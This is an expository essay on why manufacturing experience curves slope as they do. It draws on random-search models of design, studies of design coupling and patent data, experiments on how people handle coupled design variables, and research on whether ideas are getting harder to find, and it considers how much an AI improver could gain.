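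How much extra thinking can replace production depends on what production contributed. If production mainly paid for research or made it worthwhile, as at the chemicals firm, AI could do much of that work before the factory has made many units. But when production supplied information, such as which joints fail only after months of use, the robots still have to be built and run before anyone can study the failures. The wartime figures cannot be used to separate these contributions, because they include everything that grew with production as experience.

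## Search models in which each improvement takes exponentially more work

The model of steps assumed that the work can grow exponentially from one improvement to the next, and search models give a reason why. If an improver finds better designs by trying new ones and keeping those that cost less, each success lowers the cost that the next design has to beat, so fewer designs qualify.

### Drawing designs at random

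*Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) explains experience curves by random search within a fixed population of technological possibilities. In the simplest version, the product has a single part. The improver draws a new design at random and keeps it only if it costs less than the current one.

Suppose the starting cost is 1 and a new design is equally likely to cost anything between 0 and 1. The chance that it is cheaper than the current design then equals the current cost. At a cost of 0.1, one try in ten succeeds, and at 0.01, one in a hundred. A successful design costs, on average, half as much as the one it replaces, so the next success takes about twice as many tries.

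The exact average is easy to find, because the cost after t tries is the lowest of t random numbers (or 1, if t is zero). The chance that all of them exceed some value x is (1 − x)^t. Adding this up over all values of x from 0 to 1 gives

c(t) = ∫ (1 − x)^t dx = 1/(1 + t)

The average cost is 0.1 after 9 tries, 0.01 after 99 and 0.001 after 999. In the long run this is a power law with an exponent of 1, so cost halves whenever the number of tries doubles. The start is slower: cost falls by 33% between the first try and the second, and by 48% between the tenth and the twentieth. Muth counted a slow start among the facts about manufacturing that the theory fits, together with irregular improvements and an eventual end to cost reduction. (The formula above never reaches an end, because it allows for designs that cost almost nothing. A finite list of designs would run out.)

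The searcher does not change during the search, so the ten-thousandth try takes no longer than the first and is just as likely to find any given design. In the notation of the model of steps, a is positive and h is zero.

A curve that falls by 50% per doubling is too steep for most products. Making good designs rarer can flatten it. In this version, the chance that a random design costs less than c is proportional to c^γ, where γ measures how hard a part is to improve. Setting γ = 1 gives the model above. With γ = 2, once the cost has reached 0.1, one try in a hundred lowers it further, and cost falls as the number of tries to the power −1/2. In general, the exponent is −1/γ.

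### Parts that must change together

Real products have many parts, and a cheaper version of one can make another more expensive. *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation* (Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues, 1998) added such interactions to a model of learning on the shop floor. The simulations matched observed experience curves when the model's six parameters were given suitable values. The match is only modest support for the model because there were so many parameters to adjust. The simulations also didn't yield a formula for the slope.

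McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, simplified that model until they could derive one. Their product has n parts, which can also be steps in a production process. One of their examples is moving a box across a room, which a factory might do first with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. Each part affects the cost of d parts, counting itself. The search repeats four steps:

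1. Pick a part at random.
2. Look up which parts depend on it.
3. Draw a new cost at random for the part and for everything that depends on it.
4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, keep them all; otherwise, keep none.

The lookup uses a design structure matrix, a grid in which engineers record which parts of a product affect which others.

The fourth step slows progress because three draws are far less likely to be low enough together than one draw is on its own. If γ = 1, the chance that d random costs add up to less than the current total C is C^d divided by d!, where d! is 1 for one part, 2 for two and 6 for three.

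| Parts changed together | Chance of success at cost 0.1 | Chance of success at cost 0.01 | Long-run learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 | 29% |
| 3 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 6,000,000 | 21% |

When cost falls tenfold, success becomes ten times rarer with one part, a hundred times rarer with two and a thousand times rarer with three. For other values of γ, the chance is proportional to c^(γd). A success still removes a fixed share of the cost on average, so

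change in c per try = −K × c × c^(γd) = −K × c^(γd + 1)

where K is a constant. This equation makes c^(−γd) grow by the same amount with every try, and cost therefore falls as

c(t) = constant × t^(−1/(γd))

once the slow start is over. If γd = 3, the exponent is 1/3 and cost falls by about 20% per doubling, as it typically does in aircraft assembly. Three coupled parts of ordinary difficulty (γ = 1) produce this curve, and so does one isolated part with γ = 3.

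The total number of parts does not appear in the exponent. If every change involves three parts, a product with a thousand parts has the same long-run slope as a product with ten. The additional parts only prolong the slow start.

### Bottleneck parts

In most products, some parts affect many others and some affect few. McNerney and colleagues show that the slowest-improving part then determines how fast the whole product improves. A part can get cheaper when the searcher picks either that part or another that affects it. Each choice changes a cluster of parts together, and the smallest cluster offers the best chance of improvement. The part's long-run rate of improvement therefore depends on the size of the smallest cluster that includes it. Design complexity, written d*, is the largest of these sizes across all the product's parts, and the exponent for the whole product is 1/(γd*).

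The slowest-improving part may matter little at first. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $90 is for parts with an exponent of 1/2 and $10 is for a part with an exponent of 1/4. After 10,000 times as many tries, the faster-improving parts cost $0.90 in total, while the slower one costs $1. The product's learning rate starts at 28% and falls towards 16%, the slower part's own rate.

A single bottleneck also makes progress uneven. McNerney and colleagues simulated several designs with seven parts. In one, four parts tied as the slowest to improve, and cost fell steadily. In another, one part improved far more slowly than the rest and came to dominate the total cost, which then stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply whenever the search improved that part.

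An improver that is very good at everything except the slowest part will therefore lower costs for a while, but its experience curve will have the same long-run slope as everyone else's.

Electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, may have a different kind of bottleneck. Atouife and Jenkins separate the stack, where the water is split, from the supporting equipment and from engineering and construction. Supporting equipment, engineering and construction make up most of the capital cost, and experience with solar power suggests that they will get cheaper more slowly than the stack. Coupling between parts is one reason, but construction costs also depend on local labour, permits and regulations, and searching for better designs does not speed up permitting.

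### What the models assume about the improver

The searcher in these models draws new costs without regard to the current design, learns nothing from failures and cannot rule out a bad idea before trying it. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better by using science, engineering and earlier designs.

They also write that γ depends partly on how effective inventors are at generating improvements. Because γ is in the exponent, a more effective inventor's advantage grows as cost falls. Suppose that γ is 1 for human inventors and 0.5 for a machine. A design that costs less than 0.01 then turns up in 1% of human tries and 10% of the machine's, a tenfold advantage. For designs that cost less than 0.0001, the advantage is hundredfold. The machine therefore has a steeper slope, as the commenter on Forethought's essay expected.

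However, some kinds of effectiveness don't change γ. An inventor who thinks of ten random designs and tries only the best of them has about ten times the usual chance of finding a very cheap one, at every level of cost. This gives a one-time gain but leaves γ unchanged. The model has no separate variable for the inventor's skill, so the remark about γ is an interpretation that McNerney and colleagues did not derive.

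The equation for the change in cost per try has the same form as Novikov's equation for a learner whose productivity declines, with γd in place of m. In the search models, however, improvement slows because better designs become scarce.

The search models prove that an experience curve doesn't require the improver to become less productive, since a searcher that works at a constant speed and never gets confused can still produce a 20% learning rate. They don't establish that people work like this searcher. If people also take longer over each try, or make more mistakes, as a design becomes more coupled, that decline adds to the effect of the growing number of tries.

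### Three ways to search better

Suppose the chance of success at cost c is q × c^m, where m equals γd* for the blind searcher. Cost then falls in proportion to (q × t)^(−1/m). A smarter searcher could have a larger q, a smaller m, or a chance of success that does not depend on cost.

**More tries per unit.** A machine might test ten variations for each robot built, where people would test one. This is the replier's one-time gain, and with γd* = 3 it lowers cost by 54%. A million times as many tries would cut cost by 99%, but the next doubling of production would still lower cost by only about 20%.

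Screening out bad ideas has much the same effect. If a simulation rejects 90% of the failures and keeps all the successes, the factory has to test only about a tenth as many designs for each success. This holds whether one design in a thousand or one in a million works. The gain would grow only if the simulation rejected a larger share of failures as good designs became rarer.

Changing fewer parts together, so that d* falls from 3 to 2, raises the learning rate from 21% to 29% when γ = 1. If both searchers start from the same cost, the product of the searcher with d* = 2 costs about a third as much as the other's after ten doublings and about a tenth as much after twenty.

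A designer who can tell which part of a failed attempt was good has a large advantage over one who sees only that the whole attempt failed. The same is true of opening a combination lock. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 possible settings, and a thief who learns nothing until all three are right may have to try every one. If each dial clicks at the correct digit, 30 tries are enough. Adding a fourth dial raises the maximum to 10,000 tries without the clicks, but only to 40 with them.

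Designers can also change the product so that its parts affect one another less, for example by standardising the connections between them. McNerney and colleagues suggest this as a way to speed up long-run improvement. Anyone who worked on the redesigned product would benefit. If a superintelligence designed a more modular robot, human engineers working on it would also have a steeper experience curve.

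Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, summarise an argument by the engineer Daniel Whitney that physics prevents machines that carry a lot of power from being as modular as computer chips. To transfer power efficiently, connected components must match each other electrically, which ties their designs together. These machines also produce side effects that engineers have to manage, such as waste heat, and they often need parts that do several jobs to save weight. Chips process information at very low power, so their designers can isolate components from one another. A robot contains motors, batteries and gears as well as chips, so better search may steepen the curve for its electronics more than for its body.

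**Small changes to the current design.** The blind searcher draws from all designs every time. Suppose instead that each try makes a small change to the current design, and that the new cost is equally likely to be anywhere within 10% of the current one. Half of all tries then succeed, however low the cost already is, and each success saves 5% on average. Cost therefore falls exponentially with the number of tries, halving about every 27 tries.

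This searcher is slower at first. It needs about 180 tries to reach a cost of 0.01, compared with 99 for a blind searcher working on one part. But it needs about 540 tries to reach a cost of one millionth, compared with about a million for the blind searcher.

McNerney and colleagues mention a possible extension to searches that start from the current design, which they note might change the model's predictions. The exponential result depends on the assumption that small changes never run out of improvements. Kauffman and Lobo give a reason to doubt this assumption in a patent application on search over "technology landscapes", in which similar designs have related costs. In their model, a firm with a poor or average design does best to search far from it, and should search closer as its design improves. The firm still faces diminishing returns, even though its tries are not independent draws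 from one fixed population.

### Which searcher a designer resembles

Engineers do all of these things. They run simulations, divide products into modules, adjust designs that already work and borrow ideas from elsewhere. Blind search through airplane parts would be a poor description of how the Wright brothers worked. In Basnet and Magee's account, they saw flying as similar to riding a bicycle, and so recognised that a pilot must actively control an airplane. Many rivals never identified control as the problem. The brothers studied how birds adjust their wing tips, then used a twisted cardboard box to work out how to warp a wing.

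Yet for most products, human designers' success rate falls steeply as the cost falls. A 20% learning rate corresponds to m ≈ 3.1, so if each unit made allows one attempt at an improvement, attempts succeed almost nine times less often each time the cost halves. Designers may still succeed far more often than blind searchers at any given cost.

This inference assumes that production is the right measure of tries. If designers make the same number of tries each year and their success rate is constant, cost should fall by a fixed percentage a year. Many technologies do improve at a steady annual rate, including those in which Magee and co-authors found no exponential growth in patents. Patents are a rough measure of tries, though, because they record ideas that inventors thought worth protecting and leave out most failures.

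Designers can also gain access to a better population of designs. In *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, Evenson and Kislev (1976) model applied research as a search through a given distribution of designs, and basic research as shifting that distribution. If both kinds of research continue at a constant level, technology eventually improves at a steady rate set by basic knowledge. The level of applied research determines only how far practice lags behind that knowledge. More applied research narrows the gap once, while faster basic research raises the rate of progress for as long as it lasts. An AI system that only ran more trials would resemble an increase in applied research, but one that also discovered new science could raise the rate of progress.

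### Complexity and measured rates of improvement

McNerney and colleagues propose a direct test, which is to calculate d* from the design structure matrices of many technologies and compare it with the slopes of their experience curves. But inventors' effectiveness and the difficulty of individual parts also affect the slope, so researchers would have to assume that these differences average out. The value of d* also depends on whether the matrix lists whole systems, such as "fuel system", or individual components. The matrices also take a lot of work to make, because they require interviews with many engineers. When Basnet and Magee looked for published matrices, they found only one for a technology whose rate of improvement they knew.

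Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, used the text of patents instead. They took the 100 most-cited patents in each of 27 fields, from aircraft to MRI scanners, and counted six words that tend to appear where inventors describe conflicts between parts or unwanted side effects: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". Relative to patent length, these words were most frequent in aircraft patents and least frequent in CT scanner patents.

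Performance in the 27 fields improved by 3% to 65% a year. The correlation between this rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, with a p-value of 0.002, so fields with fewer signs of interaction tended to improve faster. The word count accounts for about 31% of the variation. Basnet and Magee repeated the calculation for 20 random selections of 14 fields and found correlations between 0.41 and 0.81, so the result does not depend on one or two unusual fields. However, the selections overlap and are not new data.

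The test concerns improvement per year, whereas McNerney and colleagues' exponent concerns improvement per try. Basnet and Magee connect the two with a model in which all fields draw on a common pool of ideas. Ideas combine to form new ones, which can combine in turn. In one simulation, each idea tried to combine with one other per time step, with a 25% chance of success, and the pool grew by about 12% per step. Each field then turns ideas into performance according to

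yearly improvement = A × K/d

where K is now the growth rate of the pool, d is the number of parts that interact, and A measures how strongly performance responds to changes in dimensions, as when chips work better because their transistors are smaller.

In this model, each improvement requires exponentially more ideas, but the pool of ideas also grows exponentially, so performance rises at a steady rate. If the chance of combining two ideas doubled to 50%, the yearly rate of improvement would almost double, but the performance gained from each doubling of the pool would stay the same. A machine better at combining ideas could therefore speed up progress considerably without making the slope steeper.

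The patent test depends on K being the same in every field. If research grows faster in some fields, they may improve faster for that reason and not because their parts interact less.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, predict yearly improvement better by measuring how central a field's patents are in the network of patent citations, meaning how often they lie on paths that connect other inventions. Across 30 technologies with known rates, this measure's correlation with the logarithm of the yearly rate was 0.8. Singh and colleagues then used it to estimate rates for 1,757 fields that cover 97% of US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 229% for a category of network software.

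One possible explanation is that central fields benefit more from advances elsewhere. If so, coupling between parts is only one influence on the rate, and perhaps a smaller one than the supply of outside ideas. However, the two correlations are not strictly comparable, because one uses the rate itself and the other uses its logarithm.

Energy technologies can be compared by learning rate instead of yearly rate. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, found that technologies with smaller units, such as solar panels, tend to have higher learning rates than those with larger units, such as power stations. Unit size accounted for about a third of the variation. Among the technologies that consumers and firms use directly, cheaper units also had far fewer parts.

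This pattern fits the idea that complexity slows learning, but it is not a test of McNerney and colleagues' formula. In their model, the number of parts has no effect on the long-run slope unless more parts also have to change together. Wilson and colleagues attribute the faster learning to repetition, since small units offer more opportunities for it. Their data also include nuclear power, whose costs rose with experience. Search models of this kind cannot produce a rising curve, because the searcher rejects every change that raises costs.

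Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt, in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), explain differences among 12 low-carbon technologies by their design complexity and by how much each installation needs customising. They also call for researchers to compare measures of complexity systematically. All of these results call for caution, because patent words, part counts and design matrices may not measure the same thing.

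These studies cover only human improvers, so the link between complexity and slow progress fits both explanations. IIT Delhi, where Malhotra works, says in its account of the study that highly complex technologies take a long time to refine because they are extremely difficult to simulate or test in a laboratory. A machine with much better simulations might then gain most on the most complex products. Its experience curve would be steeper than people's if each improvement also made a product harder for people to simulate, while the machine's simulations kept up.

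## How human performance falls as design problems grow more complex

To measure a decline in human productivity directly, an experimenter needs design problems whose difficulty for a computer is known. If people slow down faster than the computer's workload grows, the extra slowdown is due to the people. Engineers have run such experiments since about 2002, mostly on small groups. Hundertmark (2015) remarks in *Performance in dynamic system control tasks* that surprisingly few controlled studies have examined how the size of a system affects people's ability to control it.

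### Sliders and gauges

In the standard task, called parameter design, a person moves sliders on a screen, each setting one input, until every output gauge is within its target range. An engineer does something similar when adjusting a part's dimensions until its weight and stiffness are both acceptable. Participants don't know how the inputs affect the outputs, so they have to find out by trying. Each slider moves only one gauge in an uncoupled problem and every gauge in a fully coupled one.

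Here is a coupled problem with two variables:

output 1 = 2 × input 1 + input 2

output 2 = input 1 + 2 × input 2

Suppose all inputs and outputs start at zero and the targets are 5 and 7. Someone who corrects one output at a time might first raise input 1 to 2.5, which brings output 1 to 5. Raising input 2 to 2.25 then brings output 2 to 7 but pushes output 1 up to 7.25. Lowering input 1 to 1.375 corrects output 1 but drops output 2 to 5.875. Each round leaves a quarter of the previous error, so the outputs gradually approach their targets. If each input affected only its own output, two moves would be enough.

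A person can avoid this back-and-forth by working out the four coefficients. Raising input 1 by one unit moves the outputs by 2 and 1, and raising input 2 by one unit moves them by 1 and 2. Solving the two equations gives input 1 = 1 and input 2 = 3. Four coefficients are manageable, but a coupled problem with three variables has nine, and one with five variables has 25.

### What the experiments found

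In *The Effects of Coupling on Parameter Design*, Frey and Hirschi (2002) gave 12 people problems with two to five inputs and the same number of outputs. Participants had no pen, paper or calculator, and the output gauges moved only when they pressed a button, much as a designer learns the effect of a change only after running a test. In a pilot study, many people found problems with six variables so frustrating that they refused to finish.

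With two variables, coupling slowed people only modestly, from an average of 24 seconds to 40. With three or more coupled variables, people changed their approach. Some took what looked like random steps, which got smaller as they approached the target, and almost half of the moves in a typical attempt led away from it. Others worked on two outputs at a time while the remaining outputs stayed far off target.

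Completion time grew linearly with the number of variables when the problems were uncoupled. When they were coupled, each additional variable multiplied the time by about 3.4, so a problem with five coupled variables would take about 39 times as long as one with two.

Grogan and de Weck (2016), in *Collaboration and complexity*, repeated the experiment with ten groups of three people, mostly graduate students in engineering, and added teamwork. Each group had 42 tasks, of which 27 were for individuals (nine per person) and 15 were for teams. The gauges now responded without a button, but the screen showed no numbers, so that nobody could calculate the answer. These are the median times in seconds:

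| Problem | One person | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 uncoupled variables | 14 | 32 | 33 |
| 6 uncoupled variables | 28 | not tested | 85 |
| 2 coupled variables | 14 | 31 | not tested |
| 3 coupled variables | 37 | 128 | 132 |
| 4 coupled variables | 106 | 341 | 653 |

After adjusting for practice, team size and the width of the targets, Grogan and de Weck found that each additional coupled variable multiplied the time by 2.85 (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.18). This is somewhat less than 3.4, perhaps because the gauges responded faster.

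Teams were slower than individuals because each member could see and move only some of the sliders and gauges, and had to coordinate with the others by talking. Collaboration took about 50–60% of the time for pairs and 60–80% for groups of three. Measured in total working hours, it took 70–80% for pairs and about 90% for groups of three. The effect of team size did not depend on the number of variables. A machine that did the whole team's work would therefore bring only a one-time gain, unless human teams had to keep growing as the technology advanced.

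### The same problem for a computer

Given the coefficients, a computer can solve the equations by elimination. It uses one equation to remove an unknown from all the others, and repeats this until only one unknown is left. For n variables this takes roughly 2n³/3 arithmetic operations, so doubling the number of variables multiplies the work by about eight. Both papers compare people with computers in this way. Frey and Hirschi contrast growth of 3.4^n in people with n³ in a computer, and conclude that designers should avoid coupling because of the limits of human cognition, not because of a general principle of good design. Neither paper applies the comparison to experience curves.

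The comparison is fair even though the participants did not know the coefficients, because a computer in their position could find them quickly. It could move each slider once and record how far every gauge moved, which would reveal all n² coefficients in n trials. In one more trial it could set every slider correctly, so the task itself does not require exponentially many trials. With five variables it would need six trials, or a few more if the gauges are hard to read precisely.

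Frey and Hirschi explain this growth with a rough approximation in which participants sample at random from a limited region around the target. If there are n variables and the region is s times as wide as the target in every direction, each try has a 1/s^n chance of a hit, so finding the target takes s^n tries on average. The target covered 5% of each gauge, so blind search over the full range would give s = 20. Participants did far better, with a measured s of 3.4, but each added variable still multiplied the time they needed. Coupled parts slow the blind search in McNerney and colleagues' model for the same reason.

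However, the evidence that human effort grows exponentially is weaker than the contrast with n³ suggests. In *Perception of Complexity in Engineering Design*, Grogan (2021) fitted a power law to the 374 completion times from the 2016 experiment. He defined a problem's complexity as its number of nonzero coefficients, which is N for N uncoupled variables and N² for N coupled ones. Completion time grew as complexity to the power 1.343, or about N^2.7 for coupled problems, which is slightly slower than the growth in the computer's arithmetic.

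Experiments with two to four variables can't distinguish the two formulas. Going from two coupled variables to four should multiply the time by 8 under the exponential and by 6 under the power law, and the median time for individuals rose 7.7-fold. At ten variables the predictions differ almost sixtyfold. Frey and Hirschi's data extend to five variables, but a power law with an exponent of 4 would give the same 39-fold increase between two and five. Solution times rise steeply over this range, but the experiments don't establish whether the growth stays exponential beyond it.

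Even under the power law, the computer's trials grow only in proportion to N, while people's grow as N^2.7 if they spend about the same time on each trial. The computer's advantage matters for manufacturing because arithmetic is quick, but each trial may require building and testing something.

### Differences between people

In the 2016 data, a slow person was slow by the same percentage on uncoupled problems, however many variables there were. On coupled problems, people differed in how much each further variable slowed them down, and Grogan and de Weck could drop a constant factor for each person from their statistical model with almost no loss. By their estimates, someone one standard deviation slower than average takes about 18% longer than average with two coupled variables and 39% longer with four.

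The equivalent effect was very small among people taking tests. In the design problems, it appears only when the variables interact, as the declining-productivity explanation predicts. However, the evidence covers only three problem sizes and is noisy, with individual times typically differing from the model's predictions by a factor of 1.8.

Grogan estimated a separate exponent for each of the 30 people and ten teams. It measures how fast a solver's effort rises with complexity, whether because of ability, knowledge, tools or teamwork. He calls it the "perception of complexity", though it has little to do with opinions about how complex a problem is. The exponents ranged from 1.105 to 1.602. That difference alone would make the solver with the highest exponent take twice as long as the one with the lowest when there are two coupled variables, and four times as long when there are four.

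Grogan uses the exponent to explain why engineering projects exceed their budgets. If whoever estimates the effort has an exponent one standard deviation below the designers', the project overruns by 8% on the simplest problems in the experiment and by 36% on the most complex. These figures come from the fitted model, since nobody in the experiment estimated their own times.

He also proposes a model of technological progress that resembles the two explanations of experience curves. In it, better performance requires more complexity, and more complexity requires more effort:

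effort = constant × performance^(k_C × k_E)

k_C depends on the technology and k_E on the designers. Records of effort and performance give only the product of the two, just as an experience curve gives only the sum a + h. Grogan uses the example of computer chips, where performance doubles every two years and the cost of a factory every five, so the product is 0.4. Assuming k_C is 1/3, k_E must be 1.2. Designers with a k_E of 1.1 would need 29% more effort for each doubling of performance, and designers with a k_E of 1.3 would need 35% more. Over twenty doublings, this difference would compound to a factor of about 2.5.

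### How many variables a person can handle

Psychologists have tried to find how many variables people can consider at once. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, asked 30 academic staff and graduate students who were used to interpreting data to complete verbal descriptions of bar graphs showing interactions. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate. In a three-way interaction, that dependence changes with a third variable.

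Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. The decline is unlikely to result from having more bars to read, because the researchers compared one four-way problem with two three-way problems, which together held about the same amount of information. One participant said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back", according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). Halford warned that workers with too many variables to consider may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. Some of Frey and Hirschi's participants similarly attended to only two outputs at a time.

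A limit of about four also appears in research on memory. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a review article, describes a central memory store that holds three to five meaningful items in young adults. But a single item can contain a lot of information. An engineer can treat a motor as one thing with a known weight and torque, without thinking about its windings and bearings. If engineers find new concepts as fast as their technology becomes more complex, a fixed limit on the number of items need not make them less productive. The declining-productivity explanation therefore requires complexity to grow faster than the supply of these concepts with every improvement step.

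### From the laboratory to industry

The reliance on students is a minor weakness. In *Coordination and complexity*, Wöhr, Uhri and colleagues (2023) gave the one-person task to 34 people at a car manufacturer, 19 of them senior employees. Their completion times for two, three and four coupled variables matched those of Grogan and de Weck's subjects. Industry experience apparently does not help much with an abstract puzzle, although it may help a great deal with designing cars.

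Performance also declines on more realistic problems, but in a different way. In *Measuring the impact of scale and coupling on solution quality* (2014), Flager, Gerber and Kallman had students design buildings by adjusting a few variables. Solution quality fell exponentially as the number of variables grew. Coupling mattered about as much as the number of variables in problems with two or three variables, but less in larger problems. In problems with sliders and gauges, by contrast, coupling mattered more as the problems grew.

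People slow down less as complexity grows when they can see what they are building. In Sinha and de Weck (2016), *Empirical Validation of Structural Complexity Metric and Complexity Management for Engineering Systems*, participants assembled ball-and-stick models, and their effort grew more than proportionally with the structure's complexity. Grogan and de Weck give the exponent from Sinha's earlier work as 1.48. Vierlboeck, Pugliese and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Complexity at the Requirements Stage*, had 23 people assemble virtual molecules and found that time rose roughly in proportion to a similar measure of complexity. They attribute the disagreement to how the two experiments weighted components and connections. Neither result suggests exponential growth. Someone copying a visible structure can add one piece at a time and doesn't have to infer how the pieces interact.

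A larger problem is that people in the slider experiments worked without the tools engineers use. With the gauge readings and a spreadsheet, an engineer could solve the five-variable problem in minutes. The experiments therefore measured how performance declines in people working unaided, and computers have already removed part of that decline from industry. Engineers still have to decide which variables matter and build a model of how they interact. The slider experiments cannot test this, because the experimenter has already chosen the variables. Wöhr and colleagues place parameter design in only two of the six phases of product development, detailed design and testing.

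Engineers also divide their problems, and Grogan and de Weck note that most real designs are only partly coupled. If each coupled variable multiplies the time by 2.85, even far beyond the tested range, one block of twelve variables takes about 3,000 times as long as four separate blocks of three. The division is rarely perfect, so teams must combine their work and check that the whole still meets its requirements. Wöhr and colleagues had pairs of people work separately on coupled problems and combine their designs at fixed intervals. Combining them twice as often cut completion time by up to 71%. Better organisation can recover much of the time that people lose to complexity, even if their abilities stay the same.

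Computers also struggle with real design problems, which are seldom linear. If the inputs interact irregularly, a few trials reveal little about the remaining combinations, and a computer faces the same exponential growth in combinations as a person. This growth is part of the rising-work explanation. In one study that Wöhr and colleagues review, 22 people designed a desalination plant by adjusting ten variables. The best of them searched much like a well-tuned simulated annealing algorithm, a standard method that tries widely at first and then concentrates on promising designs. People's progress may therefore slow in much the same way as a computer's.

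The experiments relate effort to the number of coupled variables, while an experience curve relates it to the number of improvement steps. None of the experiments measured how many coupled variables each step adds. At a 20% learning rate, effort doubles with each step. If human difficulty with coupling caused all of this increase, and each added variable multiplied effort by 2.85, engineers would face about two more coupled variables for every three steps. That would be 14 more variables over the 21 doublings of solar capacity since 1976, which is plausible. Under the power law, the number of coupled variables would have to grow by 29% with each step, or more than 200-fold in total, and engineers would surely have divided up the design long before then. The case for a large human decline in industry therefore depends heavily on whether effort keeps growing exponentially beyond five variables,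 the most anyone has tested.

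## Whether ideas are getting harder to find or researchers less productive

The slider experiments lasted minutes, but the same dispute arises over most of a century of research. Spending on research in the United States has grown many times over since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has not sped up. Some economists conclude that good ideas are becoming scarcer. Others think researchers have become less productive, either because they have more to learn before they can contribute or because they are less able on average than earlier researchers. A third group doubts that ideas are any harder to find.

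### Progress per researcher

To measure research productivity, Bloom and colleagues divide a technology's yearly growth rate by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the average wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree, so more spending on laboratories and equipment increases this number, but a general pay rise does not. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year.

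Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has fallen in computer chips, farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has halved about every ten years. They also compared the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat with the research behind them, and found that research productivity typically fell by about 5% a year. The number of new drugs approved per researcher fell by about 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015. The years of life saved from cancer and heart disease, relative to research on those diseases, mostly declined as well. For the whole American economy, research effort has increased 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of about 41, or 5% a year.

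These declines depend on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, asks why that should be the benchmark. One alternative is to count absolute gains. The economy's productivity roughly tripled over the period, so the absolute gain per researcher fell about twelvefold, compared with 41-fold in percentage terms. For chips, counting absolute gains reverses the result. Density has doubled more than 20 times since 1971, and the number of transistors each researcher adds to a chip has risen more than a hundred-thousandfold. But percentages are the right unit for experience curves, because an improvement step is a fixed percentage cut in cost.

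The ratio can fall because the next step takes more work or because each researcher gets less done. As with the cost of a product, the data contain only the sum of the two effects. Dividing by wages might seem to correct for changes in researchers' ability, but Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, show that it does the opposite. Suppose that employers pay a fixed price per unit of ability. Then

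research spending = price of ability × total ability

average wage = price of ability × average ability

and dividing the first by the second leaves total ability divided by average ability, which is simply the number of researchers. If a laboratory replaced each scientist with two who were half as able and earned half as much, it would have the same total ability as before. The effective number of researchers would double, and research productivity would appear to halve.

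Human productivity can also rise. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, an essay on a forum about the study of progress, argues that ideas get harder to find but people also get better at finding them. Its evidence is that growth has accelerated over the long run of history and slowed only recently. Chip designers today have software that designers in 1971 lacked. If such tools have made each researcher more productive, the work per step must have grown even faster than the ratio suggests.

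### Models in which good ideas become rarer

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) tried to explain why the number of patents had stayed roughly constant for forty years while the number of researchers rose sharply. In his model, researchers draw production techniques at random and keep the best, like the improver in Muth's model of manufacturing. After K draws, the next draw has about a 1/K chance of beating all the earlier ones.

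Suppose total research grows by 5% a year. After 1,000 draws for a product, researchers make 50 more in the next year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a record. After a million draws, they make 50,000 more, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Either way, they can expect 0.05 records a year. An economy with 10,000 products would produce about 500 patents a year, however many researchers it employed, so patents per researcher would fall as research grew.

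The size of each advance depends on how common very good techniques are. Productivity grows steadily if the techniques follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a technique's productivity exceeds z is proportional to z^(−γ). Each doubling of productivity then makes better techniques 2^γ times rarer. The figures for the American economy correspond to γ of about 3, which would make them about eight times rarer. The work per improvement step therefore grows exponentially, as the rising-work explanation requires.

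This result depends on the distribution. If the chance of exceeding z is instead e^(−z), very good techniques are much rarer, and the best of K draws is close to ln K, which is 6.9 after a thousand draws and 13.8 after a million. Doubling the best draw from 6.9 to 13.8 therefore multiplies the total number of draws by a thousand, and doubling it again to 27.6 multiplies that total by a million. The work required would grow faster than exponentially with the number of doublings, and an experience curve would flatten out instead of following a power law.

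*Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), by Bloom's co-author Charles Jones, shows how steady growth can continue under these conditions. It treats ideas as combinations of ingredients, and N ingredients can form 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients give about a thousand recipes, twenty about a million and forty about a trillion. These are the numbers of draws in the last example, so productivity doubles whenever the number of ingredients doubles. If each researcher adds ingredients at a constant rate, exponential growth in the number of researchers produces exponential growth in productivity.

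In this simple version, one doubling of cumulative research doubles productivity. If very good recipes are rarer still, with a chance of exceeding z that falls as e^(−z³), it takes three doublings, close to the figure for the American economy. So the work needed for each percentage step again grows exponentially. But the model requires researchers to be remarkably good at searching. They must find the best of the trillion new recipes created by a forty-first ingredient with no more effort than they needed to search the thousand created by the eleventh.

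These causes would also limit an AI. Its owners could copy it and have the copies search in parallel, but this would not make the remaining good techniques any more common. In Kortum's model, an AI that makes ten times as many draws as people has a one-time gain. Its advantage is even smaller with the rarer techniques of the second example. An AI that could test a million times as many recipes as people would gain as much as people would from about 20 more ingredients, which would triple productivity if people had 10 ingredients but add only 2% if they had 1,000.

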